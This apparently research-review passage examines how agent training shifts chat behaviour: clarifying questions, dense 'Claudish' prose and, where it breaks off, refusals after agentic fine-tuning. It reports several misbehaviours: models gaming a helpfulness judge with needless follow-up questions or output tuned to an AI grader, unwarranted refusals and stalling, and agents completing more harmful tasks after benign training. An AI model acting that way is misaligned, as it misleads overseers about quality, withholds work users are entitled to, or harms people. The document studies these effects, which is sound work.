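The same habits help when the model would have answered poorly without them. Wu, Lee and colleagues sorted 500 entity descriptions by GPT-OSS-120B according to how accurate they were without search. Requiring the model to search improved 44% of the 350 weak or middling descriptions, but made 32% of the 150 good ones worse. When the model could choose, it searched for 30% of the entities, though in hindsight it would have done best to search for 61%. Agent training that made this model search more often could therefore improve its answers in chat, even if some of the extra searches did not help.

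Xie and colleagues found a similar trade-off across nine models. With access to search, accuracy on answerable questions rose from 55.5% to 68.8% on average, but the share of responses to unanswerable questions that rightly withheld an answer fell from 54.7% to 47.7%. The models did worst on questions that left out essential information, such as "What is the capital of Georgia?", where search can find both capitals but only the user can say whether they meant the country or the US state. The models withheld an answer on only 27.7% of these questions without search and 22.0% with it.

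## Asking the user or going ahead

When a request leaves out something only the user knows, a model can ask for it or make an assumption and carry on. Agent training can strengthen either habit, depending largely on whether the training tasks include anyone who answers questions.

Suppose a task leaves out one detail, which the agent would guess correctly 60% of the time. With the right detail it completes the task 90% of the time, and with the wrong one it always fails. If there is no user, guessing succeeds 54% of the time and asking gets no reward, because the grader treats the question as the final answer. If a simulated user supplies the detail on request, asking succeeds 90% of the time. The average reward for asking is therefore 0.54 lower than for guessing when there is no user, and 0.36 higher when there is one. Reflection AI's equation for how behaviours grow during RL divides this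 gap by the standard deviation of reward within a group of attempts, which changes its size but not its sign. For the same agent and missing detail, RL would make questions rarer if training has no user and more common if it has a simulated one.

When a task is fully specified and a user is available, asking a question usually doesn't change the result. Asking and going ahead then lead to nearly the same reward, so RL does little to remove needless questions unless the reward includes a penalty for them.

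### Beam's needless follow-up questions

In 41% of Reflection AI's general tool-use tasks, the agent received the whole request in a single message and then worked alone. The other 59% had a simulated user, which either followed a script or was a language model that gave details when asked. These conversations averaged about 13 turns and 30 tool calls, in settings such as customer service and personal assistance. The simulated user did not always give all the information at the start, so some tasks required the agent to ask follow-up questions.

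The scoring was all or nothing, so an agent that guessed one withheld detail wrongly could lose the whole reward. Asking a pointless question did not reduce the reward unless that task's criteria penalised it.

After training on this data, the model began asking unnecessary follow-up and clarifying questions in other conversations. Reflection AI had used the tasks to train the model that supplied Beam's conversational behaviour, and later merged that model with a separate agent model. Beam's huge RL run on coding, search and office work trained the agent model, so it can't have caused the extra questions. The cause was more likely a smaller set of agent tasks that closely resembled chat.

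The tool tasks may not be the only cause of the model's habit of asking questions. Reflection AI describes unnecessary follow-up questions as a common way of gaming its reward for helpful conversation. If the judge that assigned this reward gave higher scores to replies that ended with a question, chat training could have strengthened a habit that the tool tasks had introduced. About 17% of the model's SFT examples also involved tool use or collaboration with a user, so the model could have learned some of the habit by imitation before RL began.

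### How Reflection AI repaired it

To repair the problem, Reflection AI kept the tool tasks but changed the reward for ordinary conversation, adding two graders to the judge model that already scored each chat reply between 0 and 1.

One grader looked for unnecessary content, such as a follow-up question added to a finished answer. The other looked for withheld content, such as a clarifying question in place of an answer, or an unwarranted refusal. In the Lisbon example, a full plan that ends by offering unwanted restaurant tips includes unnecessary content. A reply that only asks for a budget withholds content if it could have made a useful suggestion without one.

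Reflection AI then compared the graders' flags with human labels to measure each flag's precision, meaning the share of flagged replies that had the fault. It set each flag's weight based on its precision, turned each grader's result into a factor, and multiplied the chat reward by both factors.

The company does not give the exact formula, but a made-up one shows the effect. Suppose a flag with precision P multiplies the reward by 1 − P/2, and the judge gives 0.75 to a reply that ends with a needless question and 0.5 to a plainer reply without one. If the flag is right 80% of the time, the first reply's reward falls to 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.45, and RL favours the plainer reply. If the flag is right only 40% of the time, the reward falls to 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6, and the reply with the question still scores higher. Weighting by precision therefore limits how much an unreliable grader can discourage useful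 questions.

*Grounded in Reality* (2025), which trained models on logged dialogues, also needed two separate rewards, one for what to ask and one for when to stop. Removing either reward made the corresponding skill collapse, and multiplying the two worked slightly better than adding them. With both rewards, a 7-billion-parameter model's rate of good questions rose from 0.13 to 0.41, and its accuracy in deciding when to stop rose from 0.16 to 0.93. Supervised fine-tuning raised stopping accuracy to 0.74 but lowered the rate of good questions to 0.08.

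Reflection AI reports that its penalties reduced follow-up questions and clarifications, but it gives no rate from before or after the repair, so it is unclear how large the problem was or whether Beam now asks too few questions. Whether it asks too few is worth checking because the chat prompts were general-knowledge and advice questions, which a model can nearly always answer in some form without asking anything.

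### Tasks that never reward a question

In the blog post *Why does Opus 5 feel worse to work with?*, Mun logadan (2026) argues the opposite. A good benchmark task is self-contained, meaning a model can solve it without hints or outside information. Training on such tasks, or choosing models by their scores on them, favours models that make bold, usually correct assumptions over models that stop to ask. The post presents this argument under the heading "Baseless speculation".

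The logic is sound, but a fully self-contained task has no missing details, so it penalises stopping without giving the model practice at guessing. The pressure to guess is strongest on tasks that should have been self-contained but weren't. Mun logadan thinks many benchmark tasks are like this. Reflection AI tried to filter out tool-use tasks with unclear or contradictory requests, which would weaken the pressure. How often the model asks questions before training also matters, since RL is slow to change a habit the model rarely shows.

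In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) report a controlled experiment that comes fairly close to testing the argument. They used RL to train four small models on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems, all solvable, with a reward for correct answers. Every prompt included an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer. The researchers then tested the models on problems that lacked necessary information, such as a question about the length of a speech that didn't give the speaking speed. In some cases, training cut the rate at which the models declined to answer by more than 80%.

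Shi and colleagues also replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions, for which only "I don't know" earned a reward. The table shows how often one of the models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, declined unanswerable questions after each kind of training:

| Unanswerable questions | Trained on solvable problems only | With 10% unanswerable problems |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, written by people | 8% | 85% |
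| Mathematics, made by altering competition problems | 2% | 90% |
| Factual questions | 9% | 99% |

The factual questions were nothing like the training problems, so the habit carried over to a new subject. Some of the 99% could be indiscriminate caution, because the researchers didn't test the models on answerable factual questions. On answerable mathematics, this model lost up to 7 percentage points. The experiment also measured whether models declined to answer, not whether they asked questions, and the training was single-turn and used no tools. It supports the idea that rewarding only answers can suppress a useful alternative to answering, but it doesn't directly show that agent training makes models ask fewer questions.

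Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*, did study questions in agent work. They gave a 36-billion-parameter model deliberately vague requests to find the functions in a code repository that needed changing. The agent could question a simulated user who knew the full request. The researchers trained several copies with different rewards and scored each on task success, on whether it demanded little effort from the user, and on whether it followed the user's preferences about interaction:

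| Reward during training | Task score | Low user effort | Preferences followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 38.6 | 43.7 | 69.1 |
| Task success only | 56.8 | 42.5 | 57.4 |
| Task success and preferences | 53.4 | 37.8 | 94.2 |
| Task success, preferences and user effort | 56.3 | 75.6 | 89.3 |

A session failed the effort test if the agent asked something the user could not easily answer, or if it submitted a wrong solution without asking anything. Rewarding only task success barely changed the effort score on the first task and raised it by 2 points on the second, web research. The decline in how well the agent followed preferences was much clearer. Sun, Zhou and colleagues conclude that training only for task success harms interaction, but their final scores support this better for preferences than for questions. Their simulated user also answered questions throughout, so asking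 a useful question could still help the agent earn its reward, which would not happen in a self-contained task.

The copy trained without a reward for low user effort is the closest parallel to Beam. Its user answered questions, and it received no penalty for bothering them. During training, it asked more and more questions that the user couldn't answer or would have had to investigate. The full reward subtracted 0.1 for a question the user couldn't answer and 0.5 for one that meant extra work. With those penalties, the average number of questions per session rose from 0.5 to 1.2, and most were easy to answer. The agent went from asking questions in 50% of vague tasks to asking in all of them, but still rarely asked when the request was precise.

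Chance can also affect whether a model keeps asking questions. In *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026), models learned to identify the item a speaker meant, asking up to three questions first. In one GRPO run, the model stopped asking a second question after about 8,000 training episodes. By the end, it answered after one question in 84% of the cases that needed two or three. Its reward was still 0.881, compared with 0.938 for a model trained by SFT, so someone watching only the reward might have missed how much its behaviour had changed.

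### How often models ask in chat

Chat models may have asked few questions even before developers trained them heavily as agents. In *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026) took 250 complete requests from users of a commercial assistant and made two vaguer versions of each. One left out what the user wanted done, and the other also left out details. For example, a request to summarise an article in five bullet points about its economic implications became "Help me work on this article".

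None of the seven models Zhang and colleagues tested asked a question on more than 11% of the vague requests. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model from 2024, asked on 1.2% of the vaguest ones, and the much newer GPT-5.4 asked on 10.8%. This doesn't fit well with the simple idea that more agent training means fewer questions in chat, although these models differ in many other ways. Zhang and colleagues suspect that models rarely ask because of single-turn training and rewards for direct answers, which are also features of chat training, but they did not test the same model before and after post-training.

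Their standard is also strict. A model that states an assumption and gives a useful answer still fails the test, because the benchmark treats every vague request as one that needs a question. But their experiments with one model, Qwen3.5-27B, are informative about the difference between asking more and asking well. The table gives the share of requests on which it asked something:

| Version | Goal unclear | Goal unclear, details missing | Complete request |
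|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.6% | 2.0% | 1.6% |
| Prompt encouraging questions | 38.4% | 47.2% | 42.8% |
| SFT | 82.0% | 85.6% | 6.4% |
| RL | 88.4% | 91.2% | 5.2% |

The prompt made the model ask questions about as often when a request was complete as when it was missing information. Reinforcement learning compared alternative questions at the same point in a conversation and rewarded those that recovered missing information and led to a more complete answer. After this training, the model was much better at telling vague requests from complete ones.

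The training also carried over to a separate set of ambiguous factual questions, where the model went from asking the user 1.1% of the time to 16.3%. This makes Beam's leak more plausible, since learning to ask in one kind of conversation can evidently change behaviour in another. It also suggests that a model can learn to ask without asking every user, provided that its training includes cases where it should answer directly.

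### Complaints about Opus 5 and Astra

User reports about recent models describe released models, and they are mixed. In August 2026, Mun logadan found Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 more capable than Opus 4.7 and 4.8 but worse to work with. The earlier models stopped to ask when the author's intent was unclear, while Opus 5 made assumptions and changed plans without checking. According to Enterprise DNA, an online discussion of the post drew over 500 comments, so the complaint evidently resonated with many people. However, the post includes no tests, and people who share a frustration are more likely to join such a discussion.

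Noqta, a software company's blog, reports almost the reverse. It says Opus 5 would stall or ask for clarification when instructions conflicted even slightly, while Anthropic's Fable 5 would choose a path and explain why. Both accounts could be true if Opus 5 fills in missing details but stops at contradictions. The accounts could also differ because people used different system prompts and tools.

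Reports on OpenAI's Astra models are similarly mixed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes the September version as filling routine gaps from context and asking focused questions when the answer matters. The newsletter Creator Economy found that it often explained how to do a task instead of doing it. OpenAI acknowledges in its prompting guide, which the newsletter quotes, that the model may stop when users expect it to make reasonable assumptions and keep going.

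GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, judged it excellent at very hard problems and poor at working out what the user wanted. He found that it often went beyond the task and was good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, acknowledged at the launch that the company had "more work ahead of us on making the models nice to work with". He did not give a cause, and he did not mention agent training or whether the model asks users questions.

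However, Mowshowitz also quotes a result from the research firm SemiAnalysis. Astra scored 37.6% on the alignment part of a work benchmark, four times the previous best, partly because it asked for permission before acting in healthcare and insurance tasks. A model could still be good at asking for permission and bad at asking what somebody meant.

Some early reviewers may not have used the model that OpenAI released. Keverenge (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, but not everyone is sold* that they complained of unproductive loops and abandoned tasks, and that an OpenAI employee replied that the company had made substantial changes in the three or four days before launch.

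The software around a model can also change how often it asks for clarification. *AM-Bench* (2026) tested agents on underspecified tasks in several harnesses, the programs that give a model its tools and instructions. Agents asked at an average rate of 26.6% in one harness and between 8.5% and 10.7% in the others. A user who changed both model and harness at once could easily attribute a difference of that size to the model.

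Beam is better evidence about cause than any of these complaints, because Reflection AI knew which data it had added, saw the new habit afterwards, and reduced it by changing the reward. The evidence still lacks a comparison with a copy of the model trained without the tool tasks, including how often each model shows the habit. The complaints don't identify any particular change in training. Most of them concern coding and other long tasks, so they can't even establish that Opus 5 or Astra asks less often than its predecessor in ordinary chat.

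### A chat turn and a six-hour task

The right number of questions depends on what a wrong assumption would cost. As a rough rule, a question is worth asking when

chance of a wrong assumption × cost of the mistake > cost of asking

Suppose someone wants a recipe and doesn't mention how many people are coming. If the model guesses wrong half the time and the user needs 20 seconds to notice and correct a wrong guess, guessing takes up 10 seconds of the user's time on average. Asking would be worse if the question took 15 seconds to read and answer. A recipe with a stated assumption also gives the user something to react to, so it can bring out some of the same information as a question.

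Suppose an agent is about to spend six hours on a report and has a 10% chance of having misunderstood its purpose. If a misunderstanding would ruin all six hours, guessing wastes 36 minutes on average, so a one-minute question is worth asking. But if the user has gone to bed and a reply would take eight hours, asking would waste far more time than guessing. The agent should then make an assumption and record it, unless the next step would be hard to undo.

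Timing also matters on long tasks, because a question can only save work that the agent hasn't done yet. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) gave three models 100 underspecified office tasks each, with a tool for asking the user. GPT-5.2 asked at least once in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, and Gemini 3 Flash in none. In the sessions where they asked, the first question came on average 43% of the way through the actions for GPT-5.2 and 50% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

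People seem willing to answer quite a few questions when the task is long and their first message was short. Sun, Zhou and colleagues had 33 people with programming experience work with three agents on software tasks. The agent trained to ask useful questions asked them in 98% of sessions, and participants rated the number of questions as about right in 79% of cases. They gave it nearly the same overall score as GPT-5 (3.75 and 3.79), although it resolved 71% of the problems and GPT-5 resolved 85%. Some participants still complained of generic or excessive questions.

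In Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, Astra can ask a question and keep working on whatever doesn't depend on the answer, according to the newsletter Ben's Bites. Working this way can spare an agent from having to either wait or guess, so a question delays a long task much less. It would do little for somebody in a chat who wanted one short answer and got a question with it.

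## Changes in prose style and readability

In 2026 many users complained that AI models' writing had become hard to read, even when their answers were right. The style got the nickname "Claudish", after Anthropic's Claude. Yuntian Deng, a computer scientist, describes it in the University of Waterloo's *Q and A with the Experts* as the English that Claude Code and other coding agents tend to use. It squeezes complicated relationships into very short statements, with expressions such as "gated on" and "load-bearing". The terms come from so many technical fields that few readers know them all.

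In *Compile by Training*, Deng, Nie and Shieber (2026) add explicit contrasts and hyphenated words ending in "-shaped" or "-gated" to the description. They also released an online translator between Claudish and plain English, which completed over 100,000 translations in less than two weeks. People evidently recognise the style, but the translator's popularity doesn't show how common the style is or whether it appears outside coding.

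### Features that slow readers down

In *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026) measured how hard AI-generated text is to read in coding, casual chat and essays. They counted features of English that earlier experiments had linked to slower or more difficult reading. The examples below come from the models' own replies.

| Feature | Why it can slow a reader | Example |
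|---|---|---|
| Object relative clause without "that" | The object comes before its verb, and no word marks the start of the clause | "leave the job you hate" |
| Long dependency | The reader has to remember a word until its partner arrives | "A cat who can always get up and away is…" |
| Three or more stacked nouns | The reader has to work out which noun modifies which | "horror movie soundtrack generator" |
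| Verb made from a noun | The reader may first take it for a noun | "calendar it" |
| Lifeless subject with a verb for living things | The reader expects a person or an animal | "The whole conversation is eating its own tail" |
| Word pair missing from a large reference text | Unexpected words take longer to read | "verified red against the original" |
| Words that are hard to predict from the two before them | The same, averaged over a whole text | "idempotent config reinstalls" |

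Longer sentences tend to have longer dependencies. To correct for this, Clark and colleagues grouped sentences by length and calculated how long each model's dependencies would be if its sentences had the same mix of lengths as Wikipedia's.

The study did not measure reading time or comprehension, so its counts show that a model uses constructions that tend to be harder to read, not that a particular reply is hard to follow. Many of the counted phrases are easy to read, including "the job you hate" and verbs made from nouns, such as "mirrors" and "cushions". An automated classifier also selected which verbs to count, and its error rate could differ between models' styles.

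### Fourteen models in three settings

Nine of the 14 models were recent: four Claude models from Anthropic (Fable 5, Sonnet 5, Opus 5 and Opus 5.5), three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, and the open models GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5. The other five were small open models. Two were versions of Llama 3.1 8B, one trained only to predict text (the base model) and one trained to follow instructions. Three were versions of Olmo 3 7B: a base model, an instruction-following model and Olmo Think, which reasons before it answers.

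In the chat setting, 12 of the models each held ten conversations on subjects such as learning the guitar at 40 or getting a first dog. Claude Sonnet 4.6 played the user. The models had no tools, and nearly all were told in a system prompt that this was a casual conversation and to be natural. In the coding setting, the nine recent models each looked for bugs in five real code repositories and discussed the fixes with a simulated owner. Clark and colleagues analysed only the final message of each turn, not what the model wrote between tool calls. Each of the 14 models also wrote 70 essays for school assignments, on questions such as whether to ban phones in class.

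Ten conversations per model is a small sample, so one topic that invites an odd turn of phrase can affect a model's score. Enlarging the sample would be cheap, since all the runs in the dataset cost about $212 in total.

### Human writing and translated paraphrases

To judge whether a model overuses a feature, Clark and colleagues compared its writing with human text: film and television subtitles for chat, posts from Stack Exchange (a group of question-and-answer sites) for coding, and 2,934 high-scoring essays by American school students for essay writing.

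For three of the measures, the only human figures come from the students. Subtitles and Stack Exchange posts served as the reference texts for rare word pairs, so they couldn't also supply a human rate for that measure. The researchers didn't score either collection for verbs made from nouns or for inanimate subjects.

They therefore added a comparison that needs no human writer. A translation program turned every sentence into Japanese and back into English, which keeps the meaning roughly the same but changes the wording. If a model writes "the fix the team shipped", the sentence might come back as "the fix that the team released", a plainer version the model could have used. Features that become rarer after the round trip are ones the model preferred over an alternative.

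Translation programs favour common wording, though, so they might make any text plainer, including good human prose. But if translation caused most of the difference, all the text should have changed about as much. Text from four small models, the two Llama models and the Olmo base and instruction models, changed less than the other text.

### What the recent models overuse

All nine recent models used more rare word pairs than the human writers did, and more often gave lifeless subjects verbs meant for living things. The human writing came from student essays with the spelling mistakes left in. A misspelt word creates pairs that no reference text contains, so the students' rate of rare pairs is, if anything, too high. But teenagers writing about school probably use a narrower vocabulary than adults would, so a comparison with adult essayists might show a smaller gap.

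In chat, most of the nine also had longer dependencies, more stacked nouns and more object relative clauses without "that" than the subtitles did. Subtitles record speech, and people stack fewer nouns in speech than in writing, so the difference in stacked nouns may come from the choice of baseline.

Comparisons with the translated paraphrases gave much the same results. In all three settings, almost all the recent models used more rare word combinations than their own paraphrases, and the same was largely true of verbs made from nouns, inanimate subjects and clauses without "that". But they used fewer relative clauses with "that", so they seem to prefer omitting the optional word. Stacked nouns and long dependencies were noticeably more common than in the paraphrases in chat and coding, but hardly so in the essays.

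Clark and colleagues suggest that long exchanges encourage more compression than a single essay does. Or the rigid form of a school essay may leave less room for odd phrasing. The chat result matters more for ordinary users. The features appeared in conversations about dogs and guitars, with no tools attached, so a model can write this way even when it isn't doing agent work.

### The Olmo family

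Comparing finished models from different companies can't show which stage of training is responsible. The three Olmo models provide better evidence because they belong to one family and differ mainly in post-training. The gap between a model's text and its translated paraphrase was smallest for the base model, larger for the instruction-following model, and largest for Olmo Think. Although Olmo Think is small, its rare word combinations stood out as much as those of the frontier models.

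Llama's instruction-following version used rare words and unusual verbs about as often as the student essays did, so post-training doesn't always have this effect. Something in Olmo Think's training, or the reasoning it does before answering, seems to matter more than post-training in general.

Some details weaken the comparison. Base models can't hold a conversation, so the base version of Olmo only wrote essays, by continuing a document. Olmo Think ran under its own built-in system prompt because its software discarded the one the other models received. Olmo Think is also a reasoning model that was not used in the coding sessions, and its results provide little evidence about what weeks of training with tools would add.

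### From Opus 5 to Opus 5.5

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, after Clark and colleagues had collected conversations from the other eight recent models. They put Opus 5.5 through the same procedure on September 24. It scored lower than Opus 5, meaning its prose was easier to read, in 19 of 21 comparisons (seven measures in each of three settings).

The improvement in Opus 5.5 is very probably real. In eight comparisons, the 95% intervals of the two models didn't overlap, which is a stricter requirement than ordinary statistical significance. If the two models wrote equally well and each comparison were an independent coin toss, a result at least this lopsided in favour of Opus 5.5 would happen about once in 9,000 tries. The comparisons aren't independent, though, because several measures come from the same conversations and the two measures of rare words overlap.

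Arena, a site where users compare models' answers, found a similar change in replies from August and September, according to the Chinese technology news site IT之家, in *AI写作特征减少* (2026):

| Measure | Opus 5 | Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Dashes per 1,000 words | 15.2 | 0.8 |
| Semicolons per 1,000 words | 6.10 | 1.64 |
| Words per sentence | 12.14 | 10.03 |
| Words per reply | 453 | 481 |

Sentences became shorter from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5, while replies became slightly longer. Punctuation may explain much of the drop in sentence length. An average Opus 5 reply had about 37 sentences, 7 dashes and 3 semicolons, and an average Opus 5.5 reply had about 48 sentences and roughly one dash or semicolon in all. If Opus 5.5 used full stops where Opus 5 used dashes and semicolons, that would account for most of the 11 extra sentences. Such a change would make a reply look plainer without making its ideas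 easier to follow.

The marketing agency Graphite used a broader measure to compare articles by ten models with human articles on 9,974 matched topics. The measure captures how differently two collections of text use words overall (Franzen, 2026, *Claude Opus 5.5 uses em-dashes 99% less often and sounds more human*). Opus 5 scored 0.064 against the human articles and Opus 5.5 scored 0.052. Opus 5.5 still used 2,548 words, phrases and sentence patterns at least twice as often as people did.

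The October update of Graphite's *AI Tells* (2026) reported that the word choice of OpenAI's models became less like that of people over the same period. In the original study, however, Druck (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra used dashes 88% less often than people did before ChatGPT, and well-known signs of AI writing 29% less often. The model's descriptions of what things are *not* were 12 times as frequent as people's. A developer can evidently reduce the familiar signs of AI writing while the rest of the prose gets stranger, so a fall in dashes is poor evidence of better writing.

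The evidence for Opus 5.5 includes Clark and colleagues' measures of grammar and word choice as well as the dashes. The Physics arXiv Blog (2026), in *AI writing has become harder to read. This is why*, concludes from their result that readability is a training choice. The result does suggest that a developer can reduce the problem in a very capable model, but like any comparison of releases, it doesn't show which change in training did so.

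### Training with a charge for every token

Clark and colleagues think the cause is pressure to pack information into few tokens. Human language has to be reasonably easy to produce and understand, because sentences that people keep misunderstanding tend to fall out of use. A verifiable reward doesn't impose this requirement, and the model may also have to fit its work into a limited amount of text.

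To test whether such pressure can change a model's grammar, they trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, with GRPO. The task was to turn a structured description of an event into one English sentence. Given an event "mail" with "he" as the agent, "a book" as the theme and "the kids" as the recipient, the model could write "He mailed the kids a book" or "He mailed a book to the kids". Both were correct, but the first is one token shorter. The reward was

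reward = correctness × format − λ × number of tokens

where correctness and format were each 1 or 0, and λ was the charge per token. The researchers tried charges of 0, 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1, each with and without a KL penalty, which holds the model close to its original behaviour. They ran every combination three times with different random seeds, making 24 runs.

If half of a group of 16 correct attempts at the mailing sentence use 7 tokens and half use 8, a penalty of 0.01 per token gives the short ones a reward of 0.93 and the long ones 0.92. Their advantages are then +0.005 and −0.005, which makes the short version slightly more likely at each training step.

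In standard GRPO, the trainer would next divide by the group's standard deviation, which here is also 0.005, so the advantages would become +1 and −1. A penalty of 0.0001 would produce the same advantages. Clark and colleagues left out the division for this reason. Developers who keep it may give a tiny length penalty a large effect on easy tasks, where every attempt succeeds and the rewards differ only because of length.

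The KL penalty sets a limit on how far the preference can go. If the two versions earn the same apart from length, then at the best possible policy

ln(short / long) after training = ln(short / long) before training + λΔ / β

where short and long are the probabilities of the two versions, Δ is the number of tokens saved and β is the weight of the KL penalty. The experiment used β = 0.04. Suppose the model originally wrote each version half the time. Saving one token at a charge of 0.01 would raise the short version's share to about 56%, and a charge of 0.1 would raise it to about 92%. Without the KL penalty there is no such limit, and the share can keep rising until training stops.

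Without the KL penalty, the model almost always chose the short version at any charge above zero, including over 98% of the time for the two trained constructions with an optional "that". With the KL penalty, the preference grew more gradually as the charge increased. People choose between the two versions by context. For example, they are more likely to include "that" when what comes next is hard to predict.

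Clark and colleagues then tested constructions that the model had not practised:

| Constructions | Example | Shift towards the short version |
|---|---|---|
| Related: optional "that" in new places | "sure (that) the door was locked" | Yes, with and without the KL penalty |
| Possessives | "the old house's roof" or "the roof of the old house" | Only without the KL penalty |
| Passives | "a falling branch hit it" or "it was hit by a falling branch" | No |
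| Purpose clauses | "(in order) to catch the train" | No |
| Quantifiers | "all (of) the cookies" | No, but the model already preferred the short version |

The model seems to have learned something like "leave out 'that'" and applied it to new sentences. It didn't learn a general preference for brevity, or it would also have dropped "in order". Only one of the four unrelated constructions shifted, although one of the other three had almost no room to shift.

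### Preferences that drifted by chance

In the runs with no length penalty or KL penalty, the short and long versions earned the same reward. The model's preference for the short version still drifted during training, ending anywhere from 0% to 100% depending on the seed.

This chance effect probably comes from the failed attempts. If a few of the 16 sentences contain an error and most of the correct ones happen to be long, training strengthens the long version. Next time, it may strengthen the short one instead. But once either version has almost disappeared, RL can hardly bring it back. Neutral habits may cancel out on average over many runs, but a company usually releases the model from one run, so users get whatever habits that run produced.

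A strange mannerism in a single model may therefore be due to chance. But chance should affect different developers' models in different ways, so it wouldn't explain what the nine recent models have in common unless they picked it up from one another's text.

### What the experiment leaves open

The experiment shows that a per-token penalty during RL can change which grammatical forms a model prefers, even without an instruction to write tersely, and that the preference can spread to related forms outside training. All runs used the same starting model and task, and the experiment changed one setting at a time.

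This experiment is still far from agent work, because the model wrote single sentences from structured data, used no tools, took no series of steps and had no one to report to. Dropping one word noticeably shortens a ten-token sentence. In an agent's attempt of several thousand tokens, the length depends far more on how many searches it runs and how long it reasons, so the reward for dropping a single "that" would be hard to detect among much bigger differences. A habit of clipping every sentence would shorten the attempt more, and RL could reinforce it more easily.

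The trained constructions also include only one of the difficult features in the table, the relative clause without "that". The experiment didn't produce stacked nouns or the word "load-bearing". And a shorter sentence isn't necessarily harder to read, since most readers would prefer "all the cookies" to "all of the cookies", or not notice the difference.

Some developers penalize length during training, as Reflection AI did with Beam's agent. But verifiable rewards don't produce brevity by themselves, and the replies of Amazon's model grew longer until the team added a length penalty. If brevity is what makes the prose worse, agent training without a length penalty or a tight limit on text should do less harm.

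### Explanations written for other models

Jackson Kernion, an Anthropic engineer who works on fine-tuning Claude, gave a different account in September 2026 when explaining why Opus 4.6 was the last Claude model to write really well. According to IT之家's report, *Anthropic工程师解释为何Claude写作变差* (2026), he said that later models had more training on mathematics and code, as well as a great deal of training in writing technical explanations for other AI models. Kernion considers the training in technical explanations the main source of Claudish.

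An AI reader can keep a whole document in view and pick up on small hints, so it can keep track of a subject that appeared 30 words ago or a label that the text defined once in passing. Suppose a developer rewards an explanation whenever a second model can use it to answer questions correctly. A dense version and a plain version would then earn the same reward, so the training wouldn't favor the plain one. Kernion compares the outcome to a group of people who mostly talk to one another and develop a way of speaking that outsiders struggle to follow.

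According to Kernion, the more a developer trains on mathematics and code, the more it has to reward explanations that people find concise and easy to follow. He thinks Anthropic balanced the two better in Opus 5.5. He says he hadn't been this pleased with a model's writing since Opus 4.6, though he doesn't call it better than Opus 4.6.

Kernion's account deserves some weight because he knows how Anthropic trained these models, which Clark and colleagues could only guess at. But he gives no figures and no comparison between versions trained with and without these explanations. Engineers can be wrong about why a model changed when many things changed at once.

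Clark and colleagues blame the pressure for brevity, while Kernion recommends rewarding concise explanations, but they may mostly mean different things by brevity. A writer can shorten a reply by making fewer points or by squeezing the same points into fewer words, and only squeezing makes sentences harder to read. Opus 5.5's slightly longer replies and shorter sentences would be consistent with less squeezing, whichever reward caused it.

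Models' use of dashes may have a separate cause. Freeburg (2026) argues in *The Last Fingerprint* that models pick up dashes from text written in markdown, the simple formatting code used on many technical sites, and that training on human preferences then amplifies or removes them. When asked for essays, Opus 4.6 used 9.09 dashes per 1,000 words, compared with an average of 3.23 in a set of published human essays. Llama's instruction-following models used none. Kernion praised Opus 4.6's writing, so he must have liked it for something other than sparing use of dashes.

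### Private reasoning in public answers

Peter Henderson has suggested that the way models write in their private reasoning carries over into their answers. Recent models usually write out their reasoning before they reply. Training with a verifiable reward generally scores the final result, so the reasoning can turn into shorthand as long as it still leads to the right answer. The same weights produce the reply, so some of the shorthand may appear there too.

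Olmo Think fits this idea well, since it reasons before answering and its prose stands out much more than the instruction-following version's. It also fits the other accounts, because reasoning models get a lot of training on mathematics and code, and any pressure to save tokens would affect their long reasoning first. The explanations can also combine. For example, a length penalty might turn the reasoning into shorthand, which then carries over into the reply.

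### How to tell the explanations apart

A fair test would train several copies of one checkpoint on the same tasks, changing one part of the training in each. The experimenter would then count the seven features in the copies' replies to everyday chat prompts and also have people read the replies.

| Explanation | What to change in training | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure for brevity | Turn the length penalty on or off | Chat replies become denser only with the penalty |
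| Writing for other models | Score explanations by how well a model, or a person, can use them | Replies become denser with model readers, even without a length penalty |
| Leakage from reasoning | Let the reasoning drift, or reward plain English in it | Plain reasoning keeps the replies plain |

All three effects could occur in a model trained only on single-turn mathematics, so evidence for any of them wouldn't by itself show that agent training was responsible. Testing that also requires comparing single-turn training with agent training under the same rewards and length penalty.

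Researchers outside the big companies could try cheaper tests. Saved checkpoints from an open model's training would show whether the reasoning becomes dense before the answers do, as the leakage account predicts. Researchers could also switch off the reasoning in a finished model. If the answers immediately become plainer, the model was probably echoing its reasoning. If they stay dense, the habit is in the weights, which would be compatible with any of the three accounts.

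Clark and colleagues already have data for a rough test of Kernion's explanation. At the end of every coding session, they asked the model to write a summary file from which the session could continue later, but they left this exchange out of their analysis. Such a file is largely a note from one model to another, so if recent models have learned a special style for AI readers, the file should be denser than what the same model wrote to the repository's owner a few minutes earlier. If both are equally dense, either the model uses one style for every reader or it no longer distinguishes between the two readers.

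## Refusals, cheating and character in chat and in agent work

Refusing harmful requests is a conversational default too, and developers train it more deliberately than length or tone. Much of that training has used chat examples in which a user asks for something dangerous and the model declines. An agent can do harm that these examples don't cover, because it takes actions as well as giving answers. Agent training could weaken refusals in conversation, or it could leave them unchanged while the model misbehaves only when it has tools and a task.

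### Refusals after training on harmless tasks

Training examples that contain nothing harmful can still make an agent refuse less. Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, used SFT to train three open models on ordinary web tasks and on coding tasks, and two closed models on coding tasks only. They then gave the models harmful tasks and counted how many each one completed or refused. The last column gives the remainder, where the model neither refused nor succeeded:

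| Model and type of task | Completed | Refused | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, web | 24% → 62% | 32% → 8% | 44% → 30% |
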